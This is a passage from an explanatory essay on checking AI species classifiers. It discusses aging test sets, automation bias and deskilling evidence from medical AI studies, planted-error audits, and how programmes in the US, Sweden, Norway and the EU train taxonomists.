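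Specimens already in museums aren't safe either. In February 2024, Duke University announced that it would close its herbarium of about 825,000 specimens and seek new homes for them over the next two to three years. Mulcahy and colleagues say university museums are especially vulnerable because universities have more lucrative uses for the space. A natural history museum in Monroe, Louisiana, had to make room for sports facilities.

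A collection survives a move, but checking against it becomes harder if the specimens spend years in boxes or end up far from the people who know them. An audit that cites voucher numbers also needs a record of where each specimen went. A university could reduce the risk by agreeing on a new home, a budget for the move and continued access before it announces a closure.

### What a scan keeps and loses

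In June 2026, the Royal Botanic Gardens at Kew in London announced that it had finished digitising its 7.4 million plant and fungus specimens. *London botanic gardens digitizes 7 million specimens* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that the project took 100 staff and 42 volunteers four years and cost £15 million, about £2 per specimen. The pictures are free to use. The UK government is now funding a ten-year, £155.6 million programme to help smaller collections do the same.

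Goodwin and colleagues argued that experts could no longer visit every herbarium with relevant specimens and would have to work from digital copies. With scans, one specialist can compare specimens from several countries in an afternoon. But a scan also copies any wrong name on the label.

A scan of a pressed plant shows the outline of the leaves, their arrangement and usually their veins. The label records the place, date and collector. The scan does not show anything that faces the paper, lies inside a closed flower or is too small for the camera to resolve. Nobody can dissect a scan or extract DNA from it. These limits hardly matter for some plants, but may be a serious problem when close relatives differ in the number of stamens.

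Buckner and colleagues likewise warn that photographs often miss inconspicuous features and internal anatomy. They recommend detailed photographs when preserving the whole animal is impossible, for instance because it is too large or too rare. *Contextualising samples*, which gives guidance for European genome projects, ranks a whole preserved organism as the most desirable kind of voucher.

For a sound classifier, the original recording is the main evidence. A programme should keep the full file as well as the short clip the classifier scored, because an expert may later need to hear what came before and after it.

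### How a test set ages

Developers often keep the same set of test pictures for years to compare new versions of a classifier with old ones, but the score on those pictures gradually becomes a worse guide to how the classifier performs in use.

One reason is that species move. If wₖ is the share of pictures that show species k, and aₖ is the classifier's accuracy on that species, then:

overall accuracy = sum over all species of wₖ · aₖ

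Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate on a common species and 60% accurate on a rare one from further south. If the rare species makes up 5% of the test set, overall accuracy is about 93%. If it spreads and makes up 30% of field pictures, accuracy in the field falls to 84.5%, while the old test still gives 93%. Reweighting the test results to match the current mix of species can correct this, but only for species in the test set.

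Splitting a species can make a better classifier look worse. For example, 80 of 200 test pictures labelled as one species might turn out to show a second species that taxonomists have just described. A classifier that names all 200 correctly would then score 60% against the old labels, while one that has never learned the new species would score 100%. Someone can correct the labels if the pictures show the distinguishing character, if the two species live in different places, or if there are vouchers.

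Equipment changes as well. A new recorder may pick up different background noise, and a new wildlife camera may take sharper pictures at night. Merlin's species lists often differed even between two devices at the same count. A test set from old devices can't show how well a classifier works with new ones.

Test items can also leak into the training data. Developers collect pictures from the web, where many test sets are public, or they train on a second photograph of the same animal. If a share L of the test items has leaked:

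measured accuracy = L · (accuracy on leaked items) + (1 − L) · (accuracy on new items)

With 30% leaked, 99% accuracy on those items and 80% on new ones, the test gives about 86%. The classifier's users will get 80%.

A programme can renew its test set and still compare classifier versions. Each year, experts could label a new random sample from the places and devices now in use, without seeing the classifier's answers. The programme would keep these items from developers and store the original files, any voucher numbers and the full history of each label. After a taxonomic revision, someone would need to recheck the affected species.

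The programme should then run the old classifier on both the old and new test sets. Suppose it scores 90% on the old set and 84% on the new one, where its replacement scores 88%. The replacement is four percentage points better on the same material, but anyone who compared only the two published scores, 90% and 88%, would think the classifier had become worse.

Curators of DNA libraries face a similar choice between keeping them current and keeping them fixed. *Exploring Machine Learning for the Curation of DNA Barcode Reference Libraries* (Fontes, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) explains that new records can split or merge BOLD's groups of similar barcodes, so curators may have to check the same group again. Forensic laboratories and regulators often prefer a fixed library linked to voucher specimens. Dated versions would serve both purposes, as long as each result is labelled with the version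 it came from.

### Checks that don't need a specialist

With a well-documented collection, a careful person who can't identify the species can still catch many errors:

- **Look for impossible matches.** Mulcahy and colleagues found a sequence labelled as a skink that was a 98–99% match to a salamander. Another "skink" matched a copepod. A routine database search would have caught both before publication.
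- **Compare the specimen's picture with its name.** A photograph would quickly show whether the "clouded yellow" in BOLD was really a small brown skipper. The record has no picture, so Yakimenko and colleagues couldn't check.
- **Check the range.** The barcode of the grizzled skipper, another butterfly in their study, also matched two related species. Neither lives in the Volga-Ural region, so a range list was enough to rule them out.
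- **Compare duplicates.** Anyone with a spreadsheet could find the roughly 2,700 dipterocarp collections that had different names in different herbaria.
- **Read the record's history.** A name without an identifier, a date, a method or a voucher deserves less trust, especially if it came from an earlier barcode.

These checks work best for catching large mistakes and conflicting records. They can't show which of two herbaria has the right name for a tree, and they won't find an error that every record shares. A range list can also mislead if the species has just arrived in the area.

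Software can help sort the conflicts. Fontes and colleagues manually reviewed 52,207 barcode records of fish from groups in which BOLD had more than one species name. They marked each name as supported or inconclusive, considering how many records, identifiers and institutions agreed on it. A statistical model then reproduced 92.1% of their decisions, and a simple rule that mostly followed the majority reproduced up to 90.9%.

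Both could shorten the list of records that a specialist needs to see. But the researchers judged the fish from their database entries, without re-examining specimens, so 92.1% isn't the share of names the model got right. Majority support can also mislead when one taxonomist has recognised a new species and everyone else still uses the old name. A specialist has to re-examine the specimens to settle those cases.

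## Whether using a classifier erodes the skill needed to check it

Specialists learn to settle such cases mostly through practice, and a classifier takes over much of that practice. Trained people could lose skills they no longer use, and newcomers could fail to acquire them. People who still have the skills could also check less carefully because the classifier is usually right.

Deskilling includes both losing a skill and never acquiring it. It is easy to confuse with careless checking because both lead to missed errors, but the remedies differ. A programme may get a skilled person to check more carefully by presenting the work differently, while a lost skill takes time to rebuild.

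### The hardest task with the least practice

In the early 1980s, engineers were automating industrial plants and keeping human operators to take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this leaves operators the hardest part of the job and removes the practice it requires. An operator who once ran the plant by hand and now only watches it gradually becomes inexperienced. People build knowledge by acting and seeing the results, and it gets harder to recall when they rarely use it. When the operator has to take over, something unusual has probably happened, so the job needs more skill than normal.

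Watching an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cites research in which even highly motivated people couldn't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. Bainbridge also reports some concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The paper concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most investment in operator training.

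Not all of this applies to species identification. The operator of an industrial plant may have seconds to act, while a botanist can consult a key the next morning. A specialist who hands over the common species to a classifier still identifies the difficult ones, which may be better practice. But beginners can't start with the difficult ones, so the point about the next generation probably applies best.

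### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The strongest direct evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

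| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The detection rate with AI makes this result harder to interpret. Across 20 randomised trials, AI raised the rate by an average of 8.1 points, but in this study doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. Either their own detection had declined by more than the software could offset, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

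The patients may well have differed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers didn't know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients in the main comparison. They also had no similar centres without AI for comparison. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

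Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, and it would be surprising if they forgot what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made them less motivated and focused when the AI was off. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the examination when software reliably handles one part. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, the Polish team describe their study as hypothesis-generating.

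A larger Norwegian trial found no deskilling. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
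|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. A moderate loss is still possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors extends to a fall from 28% to roughly 23%. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 months more practice by the last period, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

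The two studies also tested different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the last period, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI. People who check a classifier usually keep working with it, so their situation is closer to that of the Polish doctors.

A Japanese team led by Okumura followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their detection rates when they worked without AI. Those who started with rates of at least 25% improved. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), calls this robust evidence but notes that the study covered one centre and that its team included developers of the software. None of the three studies included complete beginners. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had each done at least 100 examinations,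 so the results provide little evidence about people who learn with AI from the start.

### When people follow wrong suggestions

There is better experimental evidence that skilled people defer to a machine's mistakes, which researchers call automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

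| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cautions against applying these percentages to real clinics, because the AI was simulated, no patient's care depended on the ratings, and real systems make far fewer mistakes. Fewer mistakes could make the problem worse, though, because people have more reason to trust a system that is nearly always right.

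Results for the most experienced people vary. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which AI marked healthy blood vessels as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions, although there were only 30 readings per group.

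People can also miss things because the software hasn't marked them. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Someone checking an audio classifier may similarly be less likely to notice a faint Redwing in a clip it labelled empty.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had each taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The experiment had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. Wrong advice lowered accuracy about as much when physicians thought it came from a human expert. An earlier identification by another user could therefore sway an iNaturalist validator as much as the classifier's suggestion.

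People may still do better overall with AI. In a randomised Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. But auditing requires people to catch the classifier's mistakes, and they can get worse at that even while the average result improves.

### One error in a hundred

As a classifier improves, its mistakes become rarer, and people tend to overlook rare things. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching pictures for a target miss it much more often when it seldom appears. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from about 10% to 30–40%. People seem to give up searching sooner and to want more evidence before they say they have found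 something. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe tested breast-screening specialists. They missed 30% of the test cancers in their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

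Suppose a checker looks at 5,000 identifications, of which 50 are wrong. At 100 identifications an hour, that is about one error every hour. If the checker never rejects a correct name, the results would be:

| Share of errors missed | Errors found | Errors left | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 5 | 99.1% |
| 30% | 35 | 15 | 99.3% |
| 40% | 30 | 20 | 99.4% |

The true accuracy is 99.0%, so the audit result is always close to it. But a checker who misses 30–40% of the errors leaves three to four times as many wrong names in the data as one who misses 10%.

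Testing a checker beforehand may overstate how many errors they will catch in real work, where errors are rarer. If half the names in the test are wrong, the checker might catch 90% of the errors. Suppose they then catch only 30 of 50 errors in real work, or 60%. A programme that used the test result to correct the count would estimate 30 / 0.90 ≈ 33 errors instead of 50. The proportion of wrong names in the test should be about the same as in the real work.

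Any particular mistake may be much rarer than one in a hundred. The 50 errors could involve 25 pairs of look-alike species, each confused only twice. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

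There is good reason to doubt that species checkers would do this badly, because they seldom get feedback on their answers. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues cite, people missed more rare targets only when they got such feedback. Constant confirmation that nothing was there seems to have made them more reluctant to report a target. In some tasks where people classified one item at a time without feedback, they began to apply the rare category more broadly, which for a checker would mean rejecting more correct names. Checking a name against a photograph combines searching and classifying, so the 30–40% in the example shows a risk but doesn't predict how checkers would perform.

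### Planting known errors

A programme can plant errors so that checkers encounter them more often. Airport security software does something similar by inserting fake images of guns or explosives into X-ray pictures of real bags. It notifies screeners immediately after they spot one and records how many they find.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T and pointed it out after each answer. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare.

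The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. When students looked for both T and O, they improved more on whichever letter the researchers had planted more often. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at shapes like the planted letter but didn't search more of the display. A programme that uses a classifier should therefore plant mistakes the classifier makes, such as a copepod labelled as a look-alike species. It can't plant an error that nobody knows about, and practice on known confusions may do little to help people spot a new one.

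Planting errors also takes time. The extra displays raised the share of displays containing a T from 10% to 25%. If one in 100 real identifications is wrong, a programme would need to add 32 planted errors to every 100 real identifications to reach 25%, or ten to reach 10%. It's unclear whether ten would be enough, because the experiment didn't test a starting rate as low as 1%.

Planted errors also help to estimate how many real ones the checker missed:

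estimated real errors = real errors found / share of planted errors found

If the checker finds 24 of 30 planted errors (80%) and 32 real ones, the estimated total of real errors is 32 / 0.80 = 40. This estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The software has to remove the planted names afterwards so that they don't enter the records.

Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. Losing that trust is a serious problem in a control room, where rechecking every decision adds to the operator's work. It matters less in an audit, where the checker is supposed to identify each organism independently. Programmes should still tell checkers that some errors are planted, or they may think the classifier is worse than it is.

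### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Another remedy is to have the checker name the organism before seeing the classifier's answer, so that the classifier can't influence the checker's first answer. The checker also no longer has to watch for rare classifier errors, because they identify the organism in every photograph and software can find the disagreements. Rare species remain a problem, since someone who has just named hundreds of mallards may overlook an unusual duck.

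An audit can stop at the first answer. If a programme also wants the best possible final name, it can show the suggestion afterwards and let the checker reconsider. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and looking for changes from right to wrong as well as useful corrections. Here is an invented example with 1,000 photographs:

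| | Photographs | First answer right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 950 | 860 | 920 |
| Classifier wrong | 50 | 40 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 945 |

After the checker sees the suggestions, their accuracy rises from 90% to 94.5%, but the number of classifier errors they avoid falls from 40 to 25. Someone who saw only the final answers would miss the drop.

The evidence that answering before seeing the classifier's output improves the final decision is weaker than the case for using this method in audits. Sánchez proposes that clinicians form their own hypotheses before consulting AI, but presents this as part of a conceptual framework, not a tested result. In their reply to the letters, the Polish colonoscopy researchers say only that behavioural research suggests such techniques might help.

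Answering first also takes more time, because finding a name among hundreds of species is harder than confirming a suggested one, but it gives the checker practice in identification. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, and a programme could similarly reserve part of each checking session for photographs without suggestions.

### Do identification apps teach people species?

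In *Automated species identification tools as biodiversity teachers*, a talk at the World Biodiversity Forum in Davos, Brun and Zimmermann (2026) argue that these tools do teach their users about biodiversity. Beginners must learn special terms and the main groups of organisms before they can use a traditional key efficiently. An app can name a common plant at once, and when the identification is uncertain, it usually narrows the choice to a few candidates that the user can compare in a field guide. Brun and Zimmermann are building free tools for Switzerland that also cover moths, most of which only a handful of experts have been able to identify.

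Their abstract gives no data on what users learn, and they develop such tools themselves. Truong and Van der Wal found that the websites and features of popular apps differ in how much they emphasize learning and taking part in a community.

The opposing argument is that an app gives a name without the reasons for it. A beginner who identifies a field scabious with a key has to notice how the leaves change along the stem. A beginner who photographs it may get the same name without looking at the leaves, and so miss practice at checking the features that would show the name was wrong.

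In *Should we be training an AI model*, a discussion on iNaturalist's forum, a user gives the example of two bracket fungi, *Laetiporus sulphureus* and *Laetiporus huroniensis*. People who don't know that the second grows on conifers may accept the more common name at the top of the list of suggestions. Another points out that someone without botanical training may not even notice that a sedge isn't a grass.

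The thread also includes a more hopeful comparison with chess. People still learn the game and pay for coaches, even though computers have long beaten the best players. The comparison may hold for amateur naturalists, who identify species because they enjoy it, but it is less reassuring for paid work. One plant taxonomist in the thread says identification is a significant part of their job at a herbarium, while describing new species is relatively rare.

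These are arguments and anecdotes, but researchers could test them. They could randomly assign beginners to learn 50 local plants with a key, with an app, or with an app that shows its answer only after the user has guessed. A month later, everyone would identify plants in new photographs without help, then decide which of the app's answers to reject. The second task is more relevant to checking, because someone who recognises 50 common flowers might still accept the wrong name for a look-alike.

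Long-term effects on specialists are harder to judge. The studies that tracked skill before and after AI followed doctors, not taxonomists, and the longest, the Norwegian trial, lasted just over three and a half years. The falling number of taxonomists doesn't show that classifiers erode skill either, because most of the decline came before the software. Before introducing a classifier, a museum could test its staff on unlabelled specimens, then retest them every year with different ones so that nobody remembers the answers.

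## How new experts are trained and existing ones kept in practice

A museum can use yearly tests to detect lost accuracy among its staff, but staff need practice to regain it. When people retire, the museum needs successors who already have years of practice.

### How a beginner learns a group

A beginner usually starts by naming the specimens in routine samples, and a senior specialist corrects the names. Most of the specimens belong to common species, so the work can be dull, but it lets the beginner see the same species young and old, male and female, intact and damaged. Someone who has handled 300 specimens of one mayfly species is more likely to notice when the next specimen is a different species.

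In a collection, the trainee can compare these specimens with species that seldom turn up in samples, and learns not to trust every label. Many trainees then revise a genus and have to decide for themselves where one species ends and the next begins. For example, a project at George Washington University set out to train three doctoral students by having them write monographs on three groups of spiders. Ter Steege and colleagues argue that young taxonomists need support to work for years on large, difficult groups, because only experts can reliably assess the possible new species found during a revision. New techniques have slowed this work because there is more material to consult and more tests to run.

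A classifier affects each part of the training differently:

| Part of the training | What the trainee learns | What changes when a classifier names the routine samples |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised routine identification | How much a common species varies | Most of the practice disappears |
| Work in a collection | Rare species, look-alikes and wrong labels | It continues, but fewer new specimens arrive if surveys keep only pictures |
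| Revision of a genus | Where the boundaries between species lie | It continues if someone pays for it |
| Correction by a senior specialist | Which characters to trust, and when to leave a specimen unnamed | It happens less often, because the trainee names fewer specimens |

Suppose a laboratory identifies 20,000 specimens a year, 16,000 of them from common species. It introduces a classifier that handles 15,200 of the common specimens and 800 of the others, leaving 4,000 for people. Their workload falls by 80%, but the number of common specimens they see falls by 95%, from 16,000 to 800. Those 800 are the ones the classifier could not identify, so many of them will be broken or immature, and a beginner would have to learn from them what a normal specimen looks like.

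Trainees who will later audit a classifier should practise on specimens that specialists identified without it. The classifier could give trainees immediate feedback on their identifications of common species, but they would also learn its mistakes, and someone who learned a species from the classifier can't independently check its identifications of that species.

Estimates of how long training takes vary widely. In clinical microbiology, where laboratory staff also identify organisms by their appearance, *The Hidden Crisis in the Times of COVID-19* reports that initial training in one area often takes at least six months and that proficiency can take a year or more. The University of Auckland's *Taxonomy* (2019) gives 10 to 15 years for developing in-depth taxonomic expertise. Bik (2017), in *Let's rise up to unite taxonomy and technology*, writes that the training of taxonomic experts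 is often measured in decades.

These figures describe different levels of skill, and none measures how long a person takes to reach a particular accuracy. Someone who only has to confirm 200 well-known species from one region probably needs less training time than someone who revises a genus. But the first person also has to notice when a species isn't one of the 200, which is much harder to learn by studying only those 200. A programme could measure progress by testing trainees every six months and comparing their scores with its specialists' scores.

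### PEET trained experts but didn't create their jobs

Joyce Longcore, a taxonomist at the University of Maine, and Mel Fuller, a retired botanist, once identified an unknown organism from photographs as a chytrid, a kind of aquatic fungus. A plant biologist told the University of Georgia Research Magazine that Longcore was among the few people anywhere who could have identified it.

The magazine uses the story to explain why the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started its Partnerships for Enhancing Expertise in Taxonomy (PEET) in 1995. The programme's rules, set out in NSF's *Partnerships for Enhancing Expertise in Taxonomy*, required each project to train at least two students as experts on a group of organisms. Projects were meant to last five years, long enough to finish a major taxonomic revision.

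In *Reflections on PEET, the Partnerships for Enhancing Expertise in Taxonomy*, Rodman (2007), a retired officer of the programme, reports that each award was worth $750,000. NSF funded 21 of the 88 teams that applied in the first round, and had funded more than 60 projects by 2007. The host institutions also contributed mentors' salaries, laboratories and access to collections, which NSF could not have paid for alone.

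An early survey found that 33 of the 42 trainees expected from the first round (79%) had full-time jobs relevant to their taxonomic interests. The others had temporary research posts or couldn't be located. A later survey, which also included trainees from the second round, found only 53% in relevant jobs. The surveys covered different groups, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but Rodman notes that the later survey suggested some of the first group had left the field.

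NSF paid $750,000 for two trainees, or about $375,000 each. The cost per trainee who found relevant work was about $480,000 if 79% did and $710,000 if 53% did. These figures overstate the cost of training, because the same money also paid for monographs and online resources, but they show how much a lack of jobs can add to the cost per working expert.

Even a relevant job may not involve identifying organisms. Rodman suspects that employers were hiring many taxonomists mainly for other skills, such as statistics, genomics or database work. Fifteen of the 33 people with jobs had found them outside the United States, where they may be valuable but don't replace American specialists who retire.

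Many projects also had trouble finding qualified students in their first year, which Rodman connects with the job situation. A lack of interest in organisms doesn't fully explain the shortage, since many undergraduates worked on PEET projects. A student considering five years of work on an obscure group of worms has good reason to worry about finding a job afterwards.

### Sweden also paid for museum posts

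In 2002 the Swedish government began trying to find and describe every multicellular species in the country through the Swedish Taxonomy Initiative. Sundin and Gärdenfors (2012), who helped run the initiative, report on its first ten years in *Svenska artprojektets vetenskapliga del*. It spent 104 million kronor on about 80 research and survey projects, and the people it supported included 17 doctoral students, 12 postdoctoral researchers and six assistant professors.

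Some of the doctoral students took on groups that nobody in Sweden had tackled before, such as moss animals, roundworms and chewing lice. The Initiative normally paid students in full for four years and contributed to their running costs. By December 2011, five had completed their doctorates, and two of them had moved to postdoctoral posts that the Initiative also funded.

Unlike PEET, the Swedish scheme supported the institutions that might employ these people later. Museums received about 20 million kronor a year to look after collections, put records online and build up expertise. Museums in Stockholm, Gothenburg and Uppsala used some of it to appoint senior curators.

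The Initiative also looked for specific gaps. It keeps an overview of the experts on each group, down to the family level, and publishes a list of funding priorities every year. In 2008 it brought together 17 fly specialists to plan how to handle the enormous catch from 75 insect traps. They divided the flies into 60 groups, and organisers eventually found experts for all but 13. Most of the 13 were small families with a manageable number of species for a student to learn, and Sundin and Gärdenfors thought them suitable for student projects.

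An independent evaluation of the Initiative in 2012 was very favourable. But Sundin and Gärdenfors also write that taxonomic research in Sweden would probably be marginal without it, so the country's new experts depend heavily on one funder. The Initiative has lasted longer than most such schemes. As of 2026, *Funding for taxonomic research*, a web page from SLU, the Swedish university that runs the Initiative, still describes annual calls for proposals.

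Norway started a similar scheme in 2009. Ekhaugen, Taugbøl and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluering av tilskuddsordningene i Artsprosjektet* that it has added more than 4,700 species to the country's list, 1,166 of them new to science. But they judged that the scheme's grants had done little to achieve their main purpose, because too little of the knowledge reached the public and the people who manage nature. A country can therefore gain experts on little-known species without the agency that monitors its rivers knowing whom to ask.

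### What a short course can teach

The European Union has put more emphasis on courses and networks. The European Journal of Taxonomy's *Taxonomy Recognition Day 2026* (2026) describes TETTRIs, a project with 17 partners and a budget of about €6 million that ran from December 2022 to May 2026. *Transforming European Taxonomy through Training, Research, and Innovations*, a summary from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that TETTRIs set aside 30% of its funding for 17 outside projects. That works out to roughly €106,000 per project.

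One of these projects trained more than 100 people from over 18 countries to record grasshoppers and crickets and identify them by sound, according to CETAF's *TETTRIs Final Event highlights the growing role of taxonomy in Europe* (2026). TETTRIs also built an online learning platform that combines theory with in-person practical courses. For longer-term teaching, Europe has the Distributed European School of Taxonomy (DEST), which began under an earlier EU project. Its main courses last five to ten working days and are open to individuals or groups of five to 20, according to CETAF's *About DEST*. Trainees can also join a research team for a week or more.

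People can do useful taxonomic work within a single course. *How a collaborative integrated taxonomic effort has trained new spongiologists* describes a course in Martinique where 14 of the 22 participants were beginners in sponge biology, and every participant completed at least one formal description of a sponge species. *Three new minute leaf litter beetles discovered by citizen scientists* came out of a ten-day field course in Borneo. *Scaling up taxonomic training through a Course-based Undergraduate Research Experience* describes four new ant species from an undergraduate course.

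In the field courses, specialists chose the group and guided beginners through the work. A participant may learn to describe one sponge and still be unable to tell it from all its relatives in next year's samples. This is another reason not to treat everyone who has described a species as a potential auditor.

Short courses are more useful for people who already know something about a group of organisms or who will keep practising afterwards. TETTRIs offered courses for future trainers on pollinators and on soil and freshwater animals. In *From Museums to Communities*, Lovric, Stathi and Casino (2026) expect these trainers to pass on what they learn in their own communities. Simões and colleagues recommend a similar system of cascading mentorship for plants, after a survey found that 48% of countries have fewer than ten active plant taxonomists.

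This could spread basic skills quickly, but it would also spread the teachers' mistakes. Trainees who will serve as independent checkers should therefore learn from more than one specialist, ideally in different museums.

CORDIS's *Strengthening Europe's taxonomic capacity* lists courses, a marketplace for expertise and ten policy briefs among the results of TETTRIs, but no jobs for its trainees. The project aimed to broaden taxonomists' career paths and has only just ended, so jobs may still follow. Its successor, TETTRIX, also includes career pathways among its aims and has €2.4 million to distribute to smaller projects, according to CORDIS. The number of TETTRIs trainees identifying specimens in 2031 would be a better measure of the project's success than the number who attended.

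### What a certificate proves

Certification schemes, such as the Society for Freshwater Science's, are meant to show that a person can identify a group of organisms reliably. As in any proficiency test, the result depends on the number and difficulty of the specimens as well as on the candidate's skill.

Suppose candidates pass if they name at least 90% of the specimens correctly. If each specimen is an independent test of the same difficulty, their chances are:

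| Candidate's true accuracy | Chance of passing with 50 specimens | Chance of passing with 200 specimens |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96% | More than 99% |
| 90% | 62% | 56% |
| 85% | 22% | 3% |

With 50 specimens, more than a fifth of candidates with a true accuracy of 85% would pass. If retakes were allowed, such a candidate would have a 53% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, so a scheme should limit retakes or count all the results together. Using 200 specimens solves most of the problem, but it requires many more well-identified specimens and perhaps a whole day of the candidate's time.

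A certificate also applies only to the organisms in the exam. Someone who passes on mayflies may know little about midges, and a taxonomic revision can make the names they learned obsolete. Certificates should therefore state the group and region they cover and have an expiry date.

Certification may help most by increasing demand for trained experts. If a water authority accepts river samples only from laboratories with certified staff, those laboratories have a reason to pay for training and to keep the people who pass. Without such a rule, a certificate mostly just adds to its holder's CV.

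### Amateur experts

Amateurs already do much of this work without a certificate or a salary. *The Role of Community Science in DNA‐Based Biodiversity Monitoring* calls hobby experts indispensable as professional expertise declines. They can specialise in one group of species for decades, and no employer can move them to a more fashionable subject.

Ellen Larsson, who is responsible for the fungus collections at the University of Gothenburg, tries to learn from skilled amateurs and to make sure their private collections survive them. In an interview in the Norwegian Biodiversity Information Centre's *The Swedish and Norwegian Taxonomy Initiatives*, Larsson calls these contacts very valuable. When Larsson began studying *Inocybe*, a genus of mushrooms, the Nordic countries had about 90 known species. They now have 232, plus 25 without proper names. An amateur who learned the genus from an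 old book would need contact with a specialist like Larsson to keep up.

A programme can ask only so much of amateurs. *Hitting the right target* points out that amateurs often describe single new species, whereas a revision usually requires formal training and long-term employment. The boundary isn't strict, since unpaid taxonomists described most of Europe's new rove beetles. But that group included retired people, some of whom may have learned their skills in paid posts that no longer exist. If so, the number of unpaid experts could fall a generation after those posts were lost.

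Amateurs also study the species they enjoy, and few choose mites. Learning was the most common motive among iNaturalist's identifiers, so asking them to keep correcting a classifier's routine mistakes may drive them away.

Public funding often isn't designed for amateurs. Only four of the Swedish Initiative's 80 projects were in its amateur category. In Norway, Ekhaugen and colleagues found that voluntary organisations could in practice get only small grants for networking, and only if a scientific institution led the application. They recommend letting these organisations apply directly and making the process much simpler. A museum could also offer practical help, such as access to its collection, a good microscope and a curator who answers letters. It would still need to plan for when an amateur stops, because it can't require anyone to work for free or to train a successor.

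### What experts can write down

If successors are hard to find, an alternative is to record what the experts know before they leave. Keys and illustrated guides have long preserved some of this knowledge. The Swedish Initiative considers a group finished only when, among other things, keys cover at least 95% of its known Swedish species.

A good key still assumes some experience. One in the Norwegian Biodiversity Information Centre's booklet separates mosses of the genus *Buxbaumia* partly by their "conspicuously large" capsules, the containers that hold the spores. Anyone who has seen a few dozen mosses will know what that means, but a beginner has nothing to compare the capsule with. Another step depends on whether a moss mostly grows in tufts or in mats, which is hard to tell from a single torn shoot.

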